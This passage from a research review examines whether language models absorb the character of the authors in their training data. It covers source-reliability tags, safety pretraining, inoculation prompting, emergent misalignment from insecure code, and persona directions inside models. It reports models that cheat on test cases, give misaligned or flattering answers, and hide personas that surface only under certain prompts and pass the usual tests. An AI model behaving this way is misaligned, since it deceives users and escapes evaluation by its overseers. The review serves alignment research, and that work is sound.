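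Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing trust. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages:

1. In the first stage, the model learned about famous people under random aliases. One text might state that "xyz" means Cleopatra, and another might ask what xyz did and answer "Queen". Each statement of an alias began with one of two tags, which were random strings. Statements with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and statements with the unreliable tag never did.
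2. In the second stage, the model read statements about new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions or answers about them.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases. The model answered better when the statement had carried the reliable tag, although the second-stage statements were equally correct under both tags. The first stage had evidently changed how much the model learned from statements with each tag. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how to learn without anyone designing the training to do this. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs with different random tags. It was larger in bigger models, first became noticeable at about a billion parameters, and shrank when the tags were less accurate.

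Krasheninnikov and colleagues report one result that doesn't fit, and they are unsure how to explain it. When they asked the model directly who an alias referred to, it did better on aliases introduced with a tag it had never seen than on those introduced with the reliable tag. When they trained on both stages together, it did better on those with the reliable tag.

No later replication seems to have appeared. If the effect holds in large-scale pretraining, a model could learn less from the factual claims of authors who are unreliable elsewhere in its training data, and labels would make those authors easier to recognise. But the model might treat a swindler as largely reliable if he is accurate about subjects such as cooking and interest rates.

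### The case for keeping bad text

The main evidence for keeping text from bad sources comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a 2025 paper by Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard. They pretrained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus 4chan posts, which made up 0% to 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts.

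| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data: ToxiGen | Clean data: Real Toxicity Prompts | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: Real Toxicity Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 31 | 50 | 46 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32 | 31 | 29 | 25 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 25 | 16 | 20 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 13 | 3 | 7 |
| Training on preferences | 39 | 30 | 27 | 13 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text. After any of the treatments in the table, it was less toxic. But toxicity under steering rose again when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the data.

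The proposed explanation is that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity along a direction in its internal activity that overlaps with the directions for other concepts, so turning it down damages them too. In a tiny artificial model with more features than dimensions, a rare feature overlapped less with the others when the training data contained more examples of it. In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activity detected toxicity slightly more accurately when the models had been trained on 4chan.

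The table somewhat overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering also made that model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose only from 2.60 to 2.88. A fairer comparison uses medium steering for the 4chan model, which gives a similar loss of 2.85. The 4chan model's toxicity was then 8 on ToxiGen, compared with 20 for the clean model, but 14 on the other set, compared with 13. When both models were tested with deliberate attacks under strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts with the 4chan model and 46% with the clean one, a gap that chance could produce.

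The 4chan posts also had no labels, so the study supports keeping bad text more than it supports labelling it. Li and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones that add toxicity labels to the pretraining text. The labels cut toxicity on ToxiGen from 41 to about 20 but barely changed it on Real Toxicity Prompts, and weak steering of the 4chan model reduced toxicity more than either method. The study measured toxicity as rude or hateful language, so it doesn't show that training on text by liars would make a model's dishonesty easier to remove.

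In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) both kept texts and labelled them. They measured how often a 1.7-billion-parameter model complied with harmful requests after safety training and a little harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. With raw web data, the rate was 38.8%. Keeping only the safest documents raised it to 43.8%, perhaps because the model had never learned what harmful text looks like. Instead rewriting harmful documents to explain the dangers, and adding examples of refusals and moral lessons, lowered it to 20.0%.

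Finally, the researchers scattered a warning tag through harmful passages during pretraining. As the trained model wrote, a search procedure discarded the half of the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. The rate fell to about 8%. The rate was about 30% when the tag was introduced only in fine-tuning, but that model had also not been trained on the rewritten documents and moral lessons, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of tagging early. The drop from 20% to 8% is a better guide, though it includes the effect of the search.

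A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), compared models that received these measures from the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. The model that never received them was trained only on safe text, and before any safety training it was the least safe of the four under ordinary sampling. It also scored 6.0% on a trivia test, against 12.7% for the model that had the rewritten and tagged material from the start. Starting partway through gave the safest results under ordinary sampling, while the search procedure worked best when the tags had been there from the start. A developer who plans to rely on labels should therefore probably add them early.

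### Labels for character and origin

All of these labels described content or a website. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) probably came closest to labelling authors' character, in *PsychAdapter*. They trained small add-ons to existing models on social media and blog posts, each paired with scores for its writer's personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They fed the scores into every layer of the model. Two psychologists then sorted generated posts into low, neutral and high levels of a trait. They were right 87.3% of the time, against 33.3% by chance.

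Character labels can therefore work, at least for traits that show clearly in a few sentences. But Vu and colleagues used personality scores that another model had estimated from the posts, so their labels described the implied authors, not necessarily the actual writers.

Current models may not need special training to respond to such descriptions. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) gave ten models the personality profiles of 290 real people and asked for first-person life stories. Other models then estimated the profiles from the stories alone, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.75 with the originals. If describing a good author in a prompt works this well, labels in the training data might add little. However, personality is easier to display than honesty, and the study did not test whether a model told to write as an honest person becomes more honest.

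Labels can also help a developer trace bad behaviour to its source. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, fine-tuned two models on five datasets and taught them to name the relevant dataset after an answer when a prompt began with a secret trigger. The models named the right dataset about 96% of the time on average. They could also refuse almost every question connected with one dataset while answering the others normally. The same method might show that a piece of bad advice resembles the work of one group of authors. But these datasets covered very different subjects, such as medicine and weapons, and groups of authors who write about the same subjects would be much harder to tell apart. A separate small classifier also identified the datasets slightly more accurately than the models did.

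### Wrong, forged and ignored labels

Judging authors is error-prone, so some labels will be wrong. Suppose that 10% of the authors in the finance example get the wrong label, and that they write as much as everyone else. The "honest" label then covers 6,300 texts by honest authors and 300 by manipulative ones. Of these 6,600 texts, 123 (1.9%) are pitches, compared with 1% if every label were right. A filter with the same errors would keep the same 6,600 texts. A wrong label therefore does no more harm here than a wrong removal, and the model still trains on the 700 honest texts that the filter would have removed.

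Even an accurate label can be too crude. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Ashkinaze and colleagues on real news outlets, which found that a single rating for each source misses how much credibility depends on the claim. Training with labels can partly allow for this, because the model can learn that dishonest authors are about as reliable as anyone else on recipes but less reliable on investments.

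Forgery is a more serious problem. A swindler who learns that developers favour some websites will try to publish there. If models learn more from reliable sources, a lie under a trusted label will do more damage than one with no label. Users can also imitate labels by typing a web address into a prompt, and invented addresses worked in both *CTRL* and Gao and colleagues' experiments. Developers can prevent this with reserved markers that ordinary text can't contain, but only if nobody else controls the model's input directly, and anyone running an open model can supply any marker.

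A model may also respond to a label wrongly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with another system's prediction and that system's stated reliability. Both models moved towards the predicted answer even when the stated reliability was 0%, which should have moved them away. These labels appeared only in prompts, and training with labels might teach a model to use them properly. Still, a developer can't assume that a model will treat "dishonest author" as a reason for distrust.

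### Bad personas that remain available

A model trained on labelled texts can still write like authors who were labelled bad. Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that would bring out unwanted text. Models trained with labels, a method called conditional training, resisted these prompts much better than ordinarily trained models, but their unwanted output kept increasing over ten rounds without levelling off. Models trained on filtered text had the same weakness, so removing text doesn't guarantee safety either.

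Wrong labels make this worse. In the finance example, manipulative authors wrote 60 of the 123 pitches labelled "honest". If one pitch appears while a model is writing under that label, the author is almost as likely to be manipulative as honest. The label protects the model well at the start of a conversation but may protect it much less after a single bad passage.

Supporters can answer that labels may confine a bad persona to contexts where the label appears. Nief and colleagues' student model, for example, named wolves as its favourite animal far more often under the system prompt it was trained with than without one. Similarly, a model might associate manipulation with the label "manipulative" and not manipulate without it. Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, relies on a similar idea.

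The drawback is that a persona confined to one label is easy to miss. Dubiński and colleagues' fish-recipe model passed the usual tests and misbehaved only when a prompt mentioned fishing. A developer who tests a labelled model only under its good label could miss a bad persona in the same way, so the tests would also have to cover the bad labels, no label at all, and ordinary conversations that resemble the texts with bad labels.

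## Does the writer's apparent intent change what identical text teaches?

Suppose two training examples contain the same flawed computer program, but in one of them the user says it is for a class on security. If a model learns by inferring what kind of person would write an answer, the two examples should teach it different things, because the one for the class suggests a writer who is helping to teach, while the other suggests one who is sabotaging the user. The view that only the text matters also allows for a difference, without appealing to a writer, because the user's request is part of the text.

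### Insecure code for a security class

Betley and colleagues tested this in their original study of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the answer contains a security hole without mentioning it. As Nadaf recounts, the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers fixed in advance. They trained another model on the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

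The two datasets contain the same answers but different requests, so the comparison rules out only the idea that the answers alone determine what a model learns. A filter that scored only the code would give both datasets the same score, although one does much more harm.

If the model infers what kind of author wrote the code, that would explain the result well. Suppose an honest programmer leaves an undisclosed security hole in 2% of programs and a malicious one in 80%. Each program with such a hole then multiplies the odds that the author is malicious by 40. When a teacher asks for a program with a hole, both programmers would almost always supply one, so the program is almost no evidence of which of them wrote it.

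But a simpler explanation is that the two sets of examples teach different behaviors. The classroom examples can teach a model to write insecure code when asked, which is just following instructions. In the original examples nobody asks for insecure code, so the model has to learn to do something harmful unprompted. That habit might spread to other subjects without the model representing anyone's motives.

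### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting generalizes the classroom request. The developer asks for the flaw during training, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two groups published the idea in October 2025 under the same main title.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this on code that cheats. For example, a user might request a function that adds up a list of numbers and give one test case, in which the list 1, 2, 3 should return 6. The training answer is a function that returns 6 whatever the list. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on this request and answer. The inoculated version adds an instruction to write code that works only on the given test case.

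They trained a small open model, Qwen 2, entirely on cheating answers of this kind. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, presumably because it had still learned to follow instructions and write valid Python. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse. The method also reduced flattery in a mathematics task, rudeness in replies to Reddit posts, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

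In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to emergent misalignment. They put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the result. When tested without the sentence, the model still wrote insecure code but almost never gave misaligned answers to other questions. A longer prompt that described the subtle errors in the code also worked, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not.

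Inoculation also works on traits unrelated to the writer's intent. Tan and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of Spanish and French answers, with "You always speak in Spanish" placed before the Spanish ones. The trained model answered in French. A general account of inoculation therefore has to cover more than malice.

Their explanation is that an instruction makes the answer less surprising, which leaves the model with less to learn. If the model gives the target token probability *p*, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for that token is *p* − 1. Suppose an instruction to cheat raises the probability of a cheating token from 5% to 80%. The size of the slope, and so the push towards that token, falls from 0.95 to 0.20. In line with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually prevented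 more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the untuned Qwen model did not follow the instructions, yet some of them still worked as inoculations.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues comes closer to the question of authors. They taught a small model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. Then they trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with only "You are Bob" as the instruction. The model learned to use capitals but mostly didn't learn to use Spanish, much as if the instruction had mentioned Spanish directly. "You are Alice" had the opposite effect, but more weakly. A name can therefore change what an answer teaches if the model already associates the name with a trait. By the same reasoning, a swindler's byline should make a difference only if the model has learned about the swindler elsewhere.

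### What inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. Tan and colleagues found that several system prompts brought the misalignment back, including "You write secure code", the opposite of what the model was trained on. They saw similar patterns in models trained on the classroom examples. The classroom request therefore probably prevents some of the misalignment and confines some of it to certain contexts.

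In a more extreme case, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a dataset that can lead a model to identify itself as Hitler, adding an inoculation instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known person of the 20th century might. The trained models never identified themselves as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so 90% of the time when given the inoculation instruction. A different instruction cut misaligned answers only from 11% to 6%, and asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless raised the rate again.

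Replacing the instruction with an invented word doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts contained a special "quarantine" token. The trained model scored 0.21 for misalignment with the default prompt and 0.51 with one that mentioned quarantine. Mentions of a sandbox or a simulation also raised the score, and negating the original instruction often failed to prevent the bad behaviour.

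Inoculation can also suppress behaviour the developer wants. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the leakage and retention of several versions of inoculation on a sports dataset. Leakage, scored from 0 to 1, is how much of the unwanted behaviour appears when it shouldn't. Retention is presumably how much of the wanted behaviour the model keeps.

| Method | Leakage: Qwen | Leakage: Gemma | Leakage: OLMo | Retention: Qwen | Retention: Gemma | Retention: OLMo |
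|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 90% | 95% | 50% |
| Ordinary inoculation | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 19% | 14% | 26% |
| Stratified inoculation | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 96% | 77% | 49% |
| Invented word | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 99% | 89% | 49% |

With ordinary inoculation, Qwen and Gemma lost most of their retention, and leakage in OLMo didn't fall at all. Stratified inoculation did much better. It uses the instruction only on examples with the unwanted behaviour and gives clean examples other prompts, so someone has to sort the examples first. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested the effect of sorting errors. Missing bad examples increased leakage at every error rate tested, but mistakenly adding the instruction to clean examples changed little. A developer who can't tell whether an author meant harm should therefore probably add the instruction.

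Inoculation is also sensitive to wording. In Wichers and colleagues' flattery experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Their early tests suggest that inoculation may weaken over longer training, and two of the six models they checked became more willing to misbehave on request. Safety training can also interfere. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), inoculation prompts often fail to produce harmful advice before training, perhaps because the model refuses. Asking the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" produced more harmful advice.

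### The same words from a reckless and a cautious speaker

Inoculation experiments measure what a model does after training. Nadaf, an independent researcher, instead looked for the inferred speaker inside the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which had no harmful fine-tuning. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, the model read the same response from a "reckless" and a "cautious" speaker. The model had written the response itself under a neutral instruction.

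For each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code), Nadaf compared the model's internal activity for 12 pairs of descriptions and kept the four directions that best captured the differences. Nadaf calls the space formed by these directions a persona subspace. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces from different fields overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. The model therefore represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer similarly. Only about 18% of the shared part lay within the equivalent subspace for style, so writing style alone does not explain the overlap.

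To test whether fine-tuning depends on these directions, Nadaf removed them from the model's activity at three layers throughout training on reckless financial advice. If the columns of *Q* are the directions and *h* is the activity, the model works with

*h* − *QQᵀh*

As noted earlier, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model no longer learned the behaviour it was being trained on. The share of reckless answers to the relevant financial questions fell from 90% to zero.

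That side effect makes the result hard to interpret. The blocked model may have been unable to represent any kind of bad adviser, in which case it never learned the lesson whose spread Nadaf wanted to study. The measurement can't settle this because both rates depend on the same judge's alignment score, so anything that makes all the answers look aligned will also make the reckless advice disappear from the measurement. Nadaf did not test whether the blocked model could still write a villain on request.

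Drake and Eberstadt's work, which Nadaf describes, is more encouraging. They removed a persona direction during training and cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while the model kept the coding behaviour it was being trained on. Removing random directions left the rate at 4.4%. In another experiment, however, they pushed a model away from the persona during training instead of removing the direction, and misalignment rose from about 24% to 51%.

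When Nadaf removed the directions from a model that was already misaligned, the rate fell by only about a third. The inferred speaker may therefore matter more for learning the bad behaviour than for producing it later.

### From the first training step to the finished model

Nadaf also repeated the comparison between insecure and classroom code, beginning with the first training step. For each test question *q*, Nadaf took a misaligned answer *a*⁺ and an aligned answer *a*⁻ of similar length and calculated

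*M* = log *p*(*a*⁺ | *q*) − log *p*(*a*⁻ | *q*)

A higher *M* means the model favours the misaligned answer more. If *u* is the first change that training makes to the model's parameters, ∇*M* · *u* is the rate at which *M* begins to rise. The small difference reported earlier was in this rate, which was higher for insecure code than for the classroom version in 69% of the groups of test prompts.

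Most of the push towards misaligned answers was common to both datasets and unrelated to bad intent. A first step on harmless chat raised *M* more than a first step on insecure code did, and a step on insecure code with the answers shuffled between requests raised it even more. We can learn about the effect of the request only from the comparison between identical programs.

The gap did not appear in the finished models' answers. Nadaf trained three models on each dataset and sampled 400 answers to the eight standard questions after 180 and 375 steps. The table gives the share that a judge scored as misaligned, which was zero before training.

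| Training run | Insecure, 180 steps | Classroom, 180 steps | Insecure, 375 steps | Classroom, 375 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25% | 6.25% | 5.25% | 6.00% |
| 2 | 1.75% | 7.25% | 4.25% | 8.00% |
| 3 | 2.75% | 4.50% | 2.25% | 7.75% |

The classroom models were more misaligned in every pair in the table, the reverse of Betley and colleagues' result. With three runs and eight questions, this is weak evidence of a real reversal. For example, the uncertainty range for the second classroom model at 375 steps runs from 1.5% to 16.5%. But the original result did not replicate in this model.

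The values of *M* still differed in the expected direction. After 375 steps, they had risen by an average of 39.5 for insecure code and 35.0 for classroom code. They started at about −79, so the aligned answers were usually still far more likely after training. A gap of 4.5 could easily have no effect on what the models wrote.

The model may also be too small. Using the same general fine-tuning method, Drake and Eberstadt found that training on insecure code began to strengthen the misaligned persona at a model size somewhere between 14 and 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, mostly at the largest sizes. A small model may detect a speaker's apparent intent but make little use of it.

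Nadaf also presented the same bad answers as the work of a different author, so that they would be less informative about the model's own character. This reduced the first training step's push towards misalignment, while a scrambled version of the added text, equal in length, had only about a tenth of the effect. The new framing also increased the overall size of the training signal by about 10%, so it changed the direction of learning rather than just weakening it. This is hard to explain if inoculation works only by leaving the model with less to learn. However, Nadaf measured only the first step and did not complete a training run on the reframed data.

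### Stated purpose and real motive

Apparent intent can clearly change what an answer teaches. The evidence comes mainly from Betley and colleagues' comparison and from the inoculation experiments, where the meaning of the added words mattered and placebos mostly failed. Nadaf's work makes it more plausible that a representation of the speaker is involved, but it covers one model and its judged answers point the other way. None of this shows that intent is special, because asking for Spanish in the training prompts affects how much Spanish the model learns to use in much the same way that asking for malice affects how much malice it learns.

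The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of an author's hidden intent because they never vary it. The insecure and classroom conditions use the same programs, written by the same people with the same motives. The researchers changed only the stated purpose, which didn't have to be true. If a saboteur falsely notes that the code is for a class, the text is the same as an honest teacher's, and a model will learn the same thing from it.

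Hidden intent could still matter if it changes the text. A saboteur might put vulnerabilities where reviewers seldom look, while an honest beginner's mistakes would be scattered more evenly. To test this, researchers could train one model on flawed programs by saboteurs and another on flawed programs by beginners, matching the flaws by type and severity and keeping the requests identical. Any difference between the models would then have to come from traces of the authors' motives in the code.

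In ordinary documents, the surrounding text often indicates a passage's purpose, as the classroom request did. A phone swindler's script might appear word for word in a training manual for new callers and in a reporter's account of the fraud. A model could learn different things from the two copies, because the manual presents the script as something to use and the account presents it as something to recognise. A developer could tell the copies apart by reading the whole document, without investigating who wrote it. If the script appears alone on a web page, the developer could add an introduction explaining what it is, though the inoculation results suggest that a model trained this way might still use the script when a prompt resembles the introduction.

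## Does human writing pass its author's character to a model?

Language models wrote almost all the harmful training text in the experiments so far, including the insecure code and the bad medical advice. A developer who chose web pages by their authors' character would mostly be choosing human writing, so it matters whether that has the same effects. Vetter and colleagues note that, as far as they know, researchers have produced emergent misalignment only with model-written text or with rewards. They tried to produce it by fine-tuning on the human writing that looked most likely to work.

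### Which web pages activate persona features

They started with four open models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Gemma 3 (27 billion). Like Wang and colleagues, they looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice. But they measured the rise against a copy of the model trained on good advice in the same field, which cancels out changes caused merely by training on medicine or law. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules) were among those that rose. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity fell.

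The researchers picked 126 promising features across the four models and strengthened them one at a time in the well-behaved models. Twenty-five caused misalignment, and these brought out several different characters. In Gemma 2, for example, one feature produced megalomania, another strict views on how men and women should behave, and a third the rhetoric of mass movements.

To see what human writing these features respond to, Vetter and colleagues took one million web documents from Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, with equal numbers from each of 24 topics. If *aᵢ*(*xₜ*) is the activity of feature *i* on token *xₜ*, a document of *n* tokens gets the score

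*Zᵢ* = (1/*n*) Σₜ *aᵢ*(*xₜ*)

Averaging over the whole document keeps a single lurid word from putting it near the top. The researchers then examined the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each of 23 features. Several subjects kept coming up:

- villains, in fiction, role-play and fan pages about manipulative or domineering characters;
- domination, in writing about coercive control, which included victims' accounts of their own abuse and reports of vigilantes that presented their violence as self-defence;
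- mockery, in sarcastic or cynical writing on almost any topic.

Most of the top documents were blogs and opinion posts on political or moral questions, or descriptions of fictional characters. Few pages of adult material activated the features, but those that did activated them strongly, sometimes just because of the pushy language of adult advertising.

The ranking selects pages for their content, whatever their authors' character. An account of escaping from a violent partner can score as high as praise for violent partners. The ranking is also only indirect evidence about where the features came from. The four models' pretraining data is secret, so Dolma 3 stands in for it, and a page that activates a feature need not have helped to create it. But fine-tuning a model on a feature's top 1,000 documents did raise that feature's activity, as expected, in 21 of the 23 cases.

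### The same material in human and machine wording

For the main test, Vetter and colleagues chose one feature each from Gemma 3, Gemma 2 and Llama. They took the top 50,000 documents for each feature and used language models to find readable ones that presented harmful behaviour without condemning it. For each of these, Llama wrote a question that the document might answer, and the researchers kept the best 1,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini then prepared two versions of the material. For the human version, it removed menus, adverts and other web clutter, with instructions to preserve the content, tone and meaning. For the synthetic version, it wrote a new question and answer, using the document only as a starting point.

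The researchers repeated both procedures with random documents. The table shows the results for the two Gemma models after training on 1,000 examples at the higher learning rate (the setting for how much each training step changes the model).

| Training data | Gemma 3: misaligned | Gemma 3: incoherent | Gemma 2: misaligned | Gemma 2: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, top-ranked documents | 4.58% | 32.08% | 2.29% | 73.33% |
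| Human text, random documents | 1.67% | 37.08% | 3.75% | 66.25% |
| Synthetic pairs, top-ranked documents | 10.42% | 9.58% | 6.25% | 16.25% |
| Synthetic pairs, random documents | 3.96% | 8.75% | 3.75% | 9.17% |

The 4.58% in the first row is the highest misalignment rate that human text produced in any of the three models, and nearly a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Synthetic pairs based on the same documents produced more than twice the misalignment and far less incoherence. All these rates are well below the 17% to 35% that the same models reached after training on harmful advice.

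Content also made a difference, at least in the synthetic pairs. Across both Gemma models and two learning rates, training on pairs based on top-ranked documents led to 50 misaligned answers out of 960, compared with 45 out of 1,920 for pairs based on random documents. After adjusting for model and learning rate, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high with the top-ranked documents. But only one of the four comparisons was convincing by itself. Vetter and colleagues also warn that the 240 answers from one trained model, 30 to each of eight questions, are not independent evidence.

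Human text showed no such pattern. The top-ranked documents caused more misalignment than random ones in Gemma 3, but less in Gemma 2 and Llama (1.25% against 2.50% in Llama).

Incoherence makes the human-text results hard to interpret, because an incoherent answer cannot count as misaligned. Among coherent answers only, Gemma 3's misalignment rate was 6.7% with human text and 11.5% with synthetic pairs, a smaller gap than in the table. But Gemma 2's rate was higher with random human documents (11.1%) than with top-ranked ones (8.6%), most likely because training had damaged the model, whatever the documents were about. The tests were also slightly uneven. For the synthetic pairs, the researchers tried a medium learning rate, which gave Gemma 2 its best results, but they report no such run for human text.

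### Format or phrasing

We can't conclude from this experiment that machine-written text passes on bad character while human text doesn't, because the two versions differ in several ways at once. The synthetic answers respond directly to a question, as an assistant would, whereas the human texts began as blog posts or stories and had questions added afterwards. The synthetic answers are also phrased the way a language model writes. And since GPT-4o-mini could change what the document said, a story about a manipulator may have become advice on manipulation, which is more harmful. GPT-4o-mini had also processed the "human" texts once.

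Vetter and colleagues leave open whether format or phrasing matters more. They suggest testing human-written questions and answers on the same themes. If people's answers misaligned the models as much as GPT-4o-mini's did, the format would be responsible. Subliminal learning that depends on a shared starting point is unlikely to have caused the effect, because GPT-4o-mini and Gemma do not have one. Question-and-answer pairs based on the documents for Gemma 3's feature also misaligned Gemma 2, which reached 10.83% with only 5% of its answers incoherent.

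The study also did not test pretraining, where an author filter would mainly be used, because the researchers could not afford to add or remove documents at that stage. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant, and that synthetic pairs do this efficiently because they are already in the assistant's format. If so, human writing could be the original source of the villain persona and still be a poor way to bring it out during fine-tuning. The models described earlier that were pretrained partly on 4chan posts show that human text can make a model's output nastier when it is included in pretraining.

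### Human mistakes in code and mathematics

In an appendix to their paper on the toxic persona, Wang and colleagues had already tried fine-tuning GPT-4o on flawed work by people. They used three datasets:

- 6,000 functions with security holes from public software, which GPT-4o had judged the most insecure in a larger collection;
- 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions;
- 1,876 faulty questions and answers on many subjects, some of which referred to a missing graph or broke OpenAI's content rules.

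For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on secure functions, good answers and ordinary code. Several models gave misaligned answers, sometimes after only five or ten training steps, but they became incoherent at the same time. When the researchers left out models that were more than slightly incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Flawed data led to only slightly more misalignment than good data, and not consistently. The toxic persona feature, which is strongly active after training on synthetic bad advice, stayed largely inactive.

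The answers that counted as misaligned were also milder. When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, one model trained on harmless Python functions recommended a polite request, then a sign, and finally urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance. By contrast, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on synthetic bad advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank.

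Wang and colleagues suspect that the incoherence comes from training a model on text it would be unlikely to write, which may especially disrupt models that have been through reinforcement learning. To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in four datasets as lightly as possible. Many of the changes were barely noticeable, yet models trained on the rewritten answers were more coherent and less misaligned. The same problem may explain why human documents damaged the Gemma models so badly.

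These results are weak evidence about bad authors, because most people who write insecure code or get a sum wrong mean no harm, whereas a model made the mistakes in the synthetic datasets on purpose. We would therefore expect little misalignment from the human data whether models infer the author's character or only the text matters. Wang and colleagues do not rule out emergent misalignment from more clearly malicious human writing, or in models that have had no reinforcement learning.

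They also found that human data can raise misalignment for reasons unrelated to its authors. A version of GPT-4o trained to answer every request already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. Training it on harmless human datasets raised that rate to as much as three times its original level. Most of the additional misaligned answers were of kinds the model had given before, such as unprompted insults and reckless instructions, so the training seems to have amplified an existing fault.

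### Popular tweets and dark traits

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) did find large changes in personality scores after training on unedited human text. They drew two sets of posts from a million public tweets. The "junk" set had tweets of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, replies and shares, and the control set had tweets of over 100 tokens that nobody had liked, answered or shared. Each set came to about 1.2 million tokens. They continued pretraining four models on one set or the other, then briefly trained all of them on the same instruction-following data. They measured personality with a multiple-choice test about what the models would do in everyday situations. The scores below, from 0 to 100, are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

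| Trait | No tweets | Long, ignored tweets | Short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

This study measured something close to values, and it selected text partly by popularity, which is not a property of the words themselves. But it did not select authors, since one person can write both a viral joke and a long complaint that few people read. It also matched the control tweets on amount of text but not on topic. About half of the rise in psychopathy also appeared with the control tweets, so much of it may come from training on tweets of any kind.

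Tweet length is a further confounder. When Xing and colleagues selected tweets by length alone, the score for obeying harmful requests was 28.6 points higher after training on short tweets than on long ones. Selecting by popularity alone made a difference of only 6.4 points. The junk tweets also damaged reasoning. Accuracy on a set of science questions was 57.2%, against 72.1% for the control, mostly because the model began answering without reasoning first. Such a model may choose the callous option in a personality test without having taken on anyone's character.

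The personality scores are erratic too. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini sorted the tweets by quality. The trained model's psychopathy score was 46.1 after training on only junk tweets and 25.8 after training on only good ones, but only 9.3 after training on a mix that was 80% junk.

### Models trained on chosen novelists

Existing language models have the information they would need to link a style with a writer. In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) fed models excerpts from 13 novels and trained classifiers on the models' internal activity. With 128 tokens of text, a classifier identified the right book about 75% of the time. It confused books by the same author, such as Jane Austen's, much more often than books by different authors. In a simpler test with George Eliot and Virginia Woolf, shuffling the words hardly affected the results, so vocabulary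 probably matters more than sentence structure. The study did not train a language model on any author's writing or measure values, so it does not show whether an author's character passes to a model.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 acclaimed authors. Each copy then wrote passages of up to 450 words in its author's style, as did human writers with graduate training in creative writing. In blind comparisons, readers with the same training chose the model's passage as closer to the author's style about 74% of the time, and general readers about 80%. The amount an author had written made almost no difference.

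Style therefore passes easily from a person's books to a model. But the readers judged only style and quality, so we don't know whether the version trained on one novelist was more honest or more cruel than the version trained on another. Testing all 30 models' values would be a cheap next step, since training each one and generating a novel's worth of text cost a median of $81. Any differences might still come from the books' subjects and not their authors' character, because the researchers specified the subject of each test passage but did not match the content of the training books.

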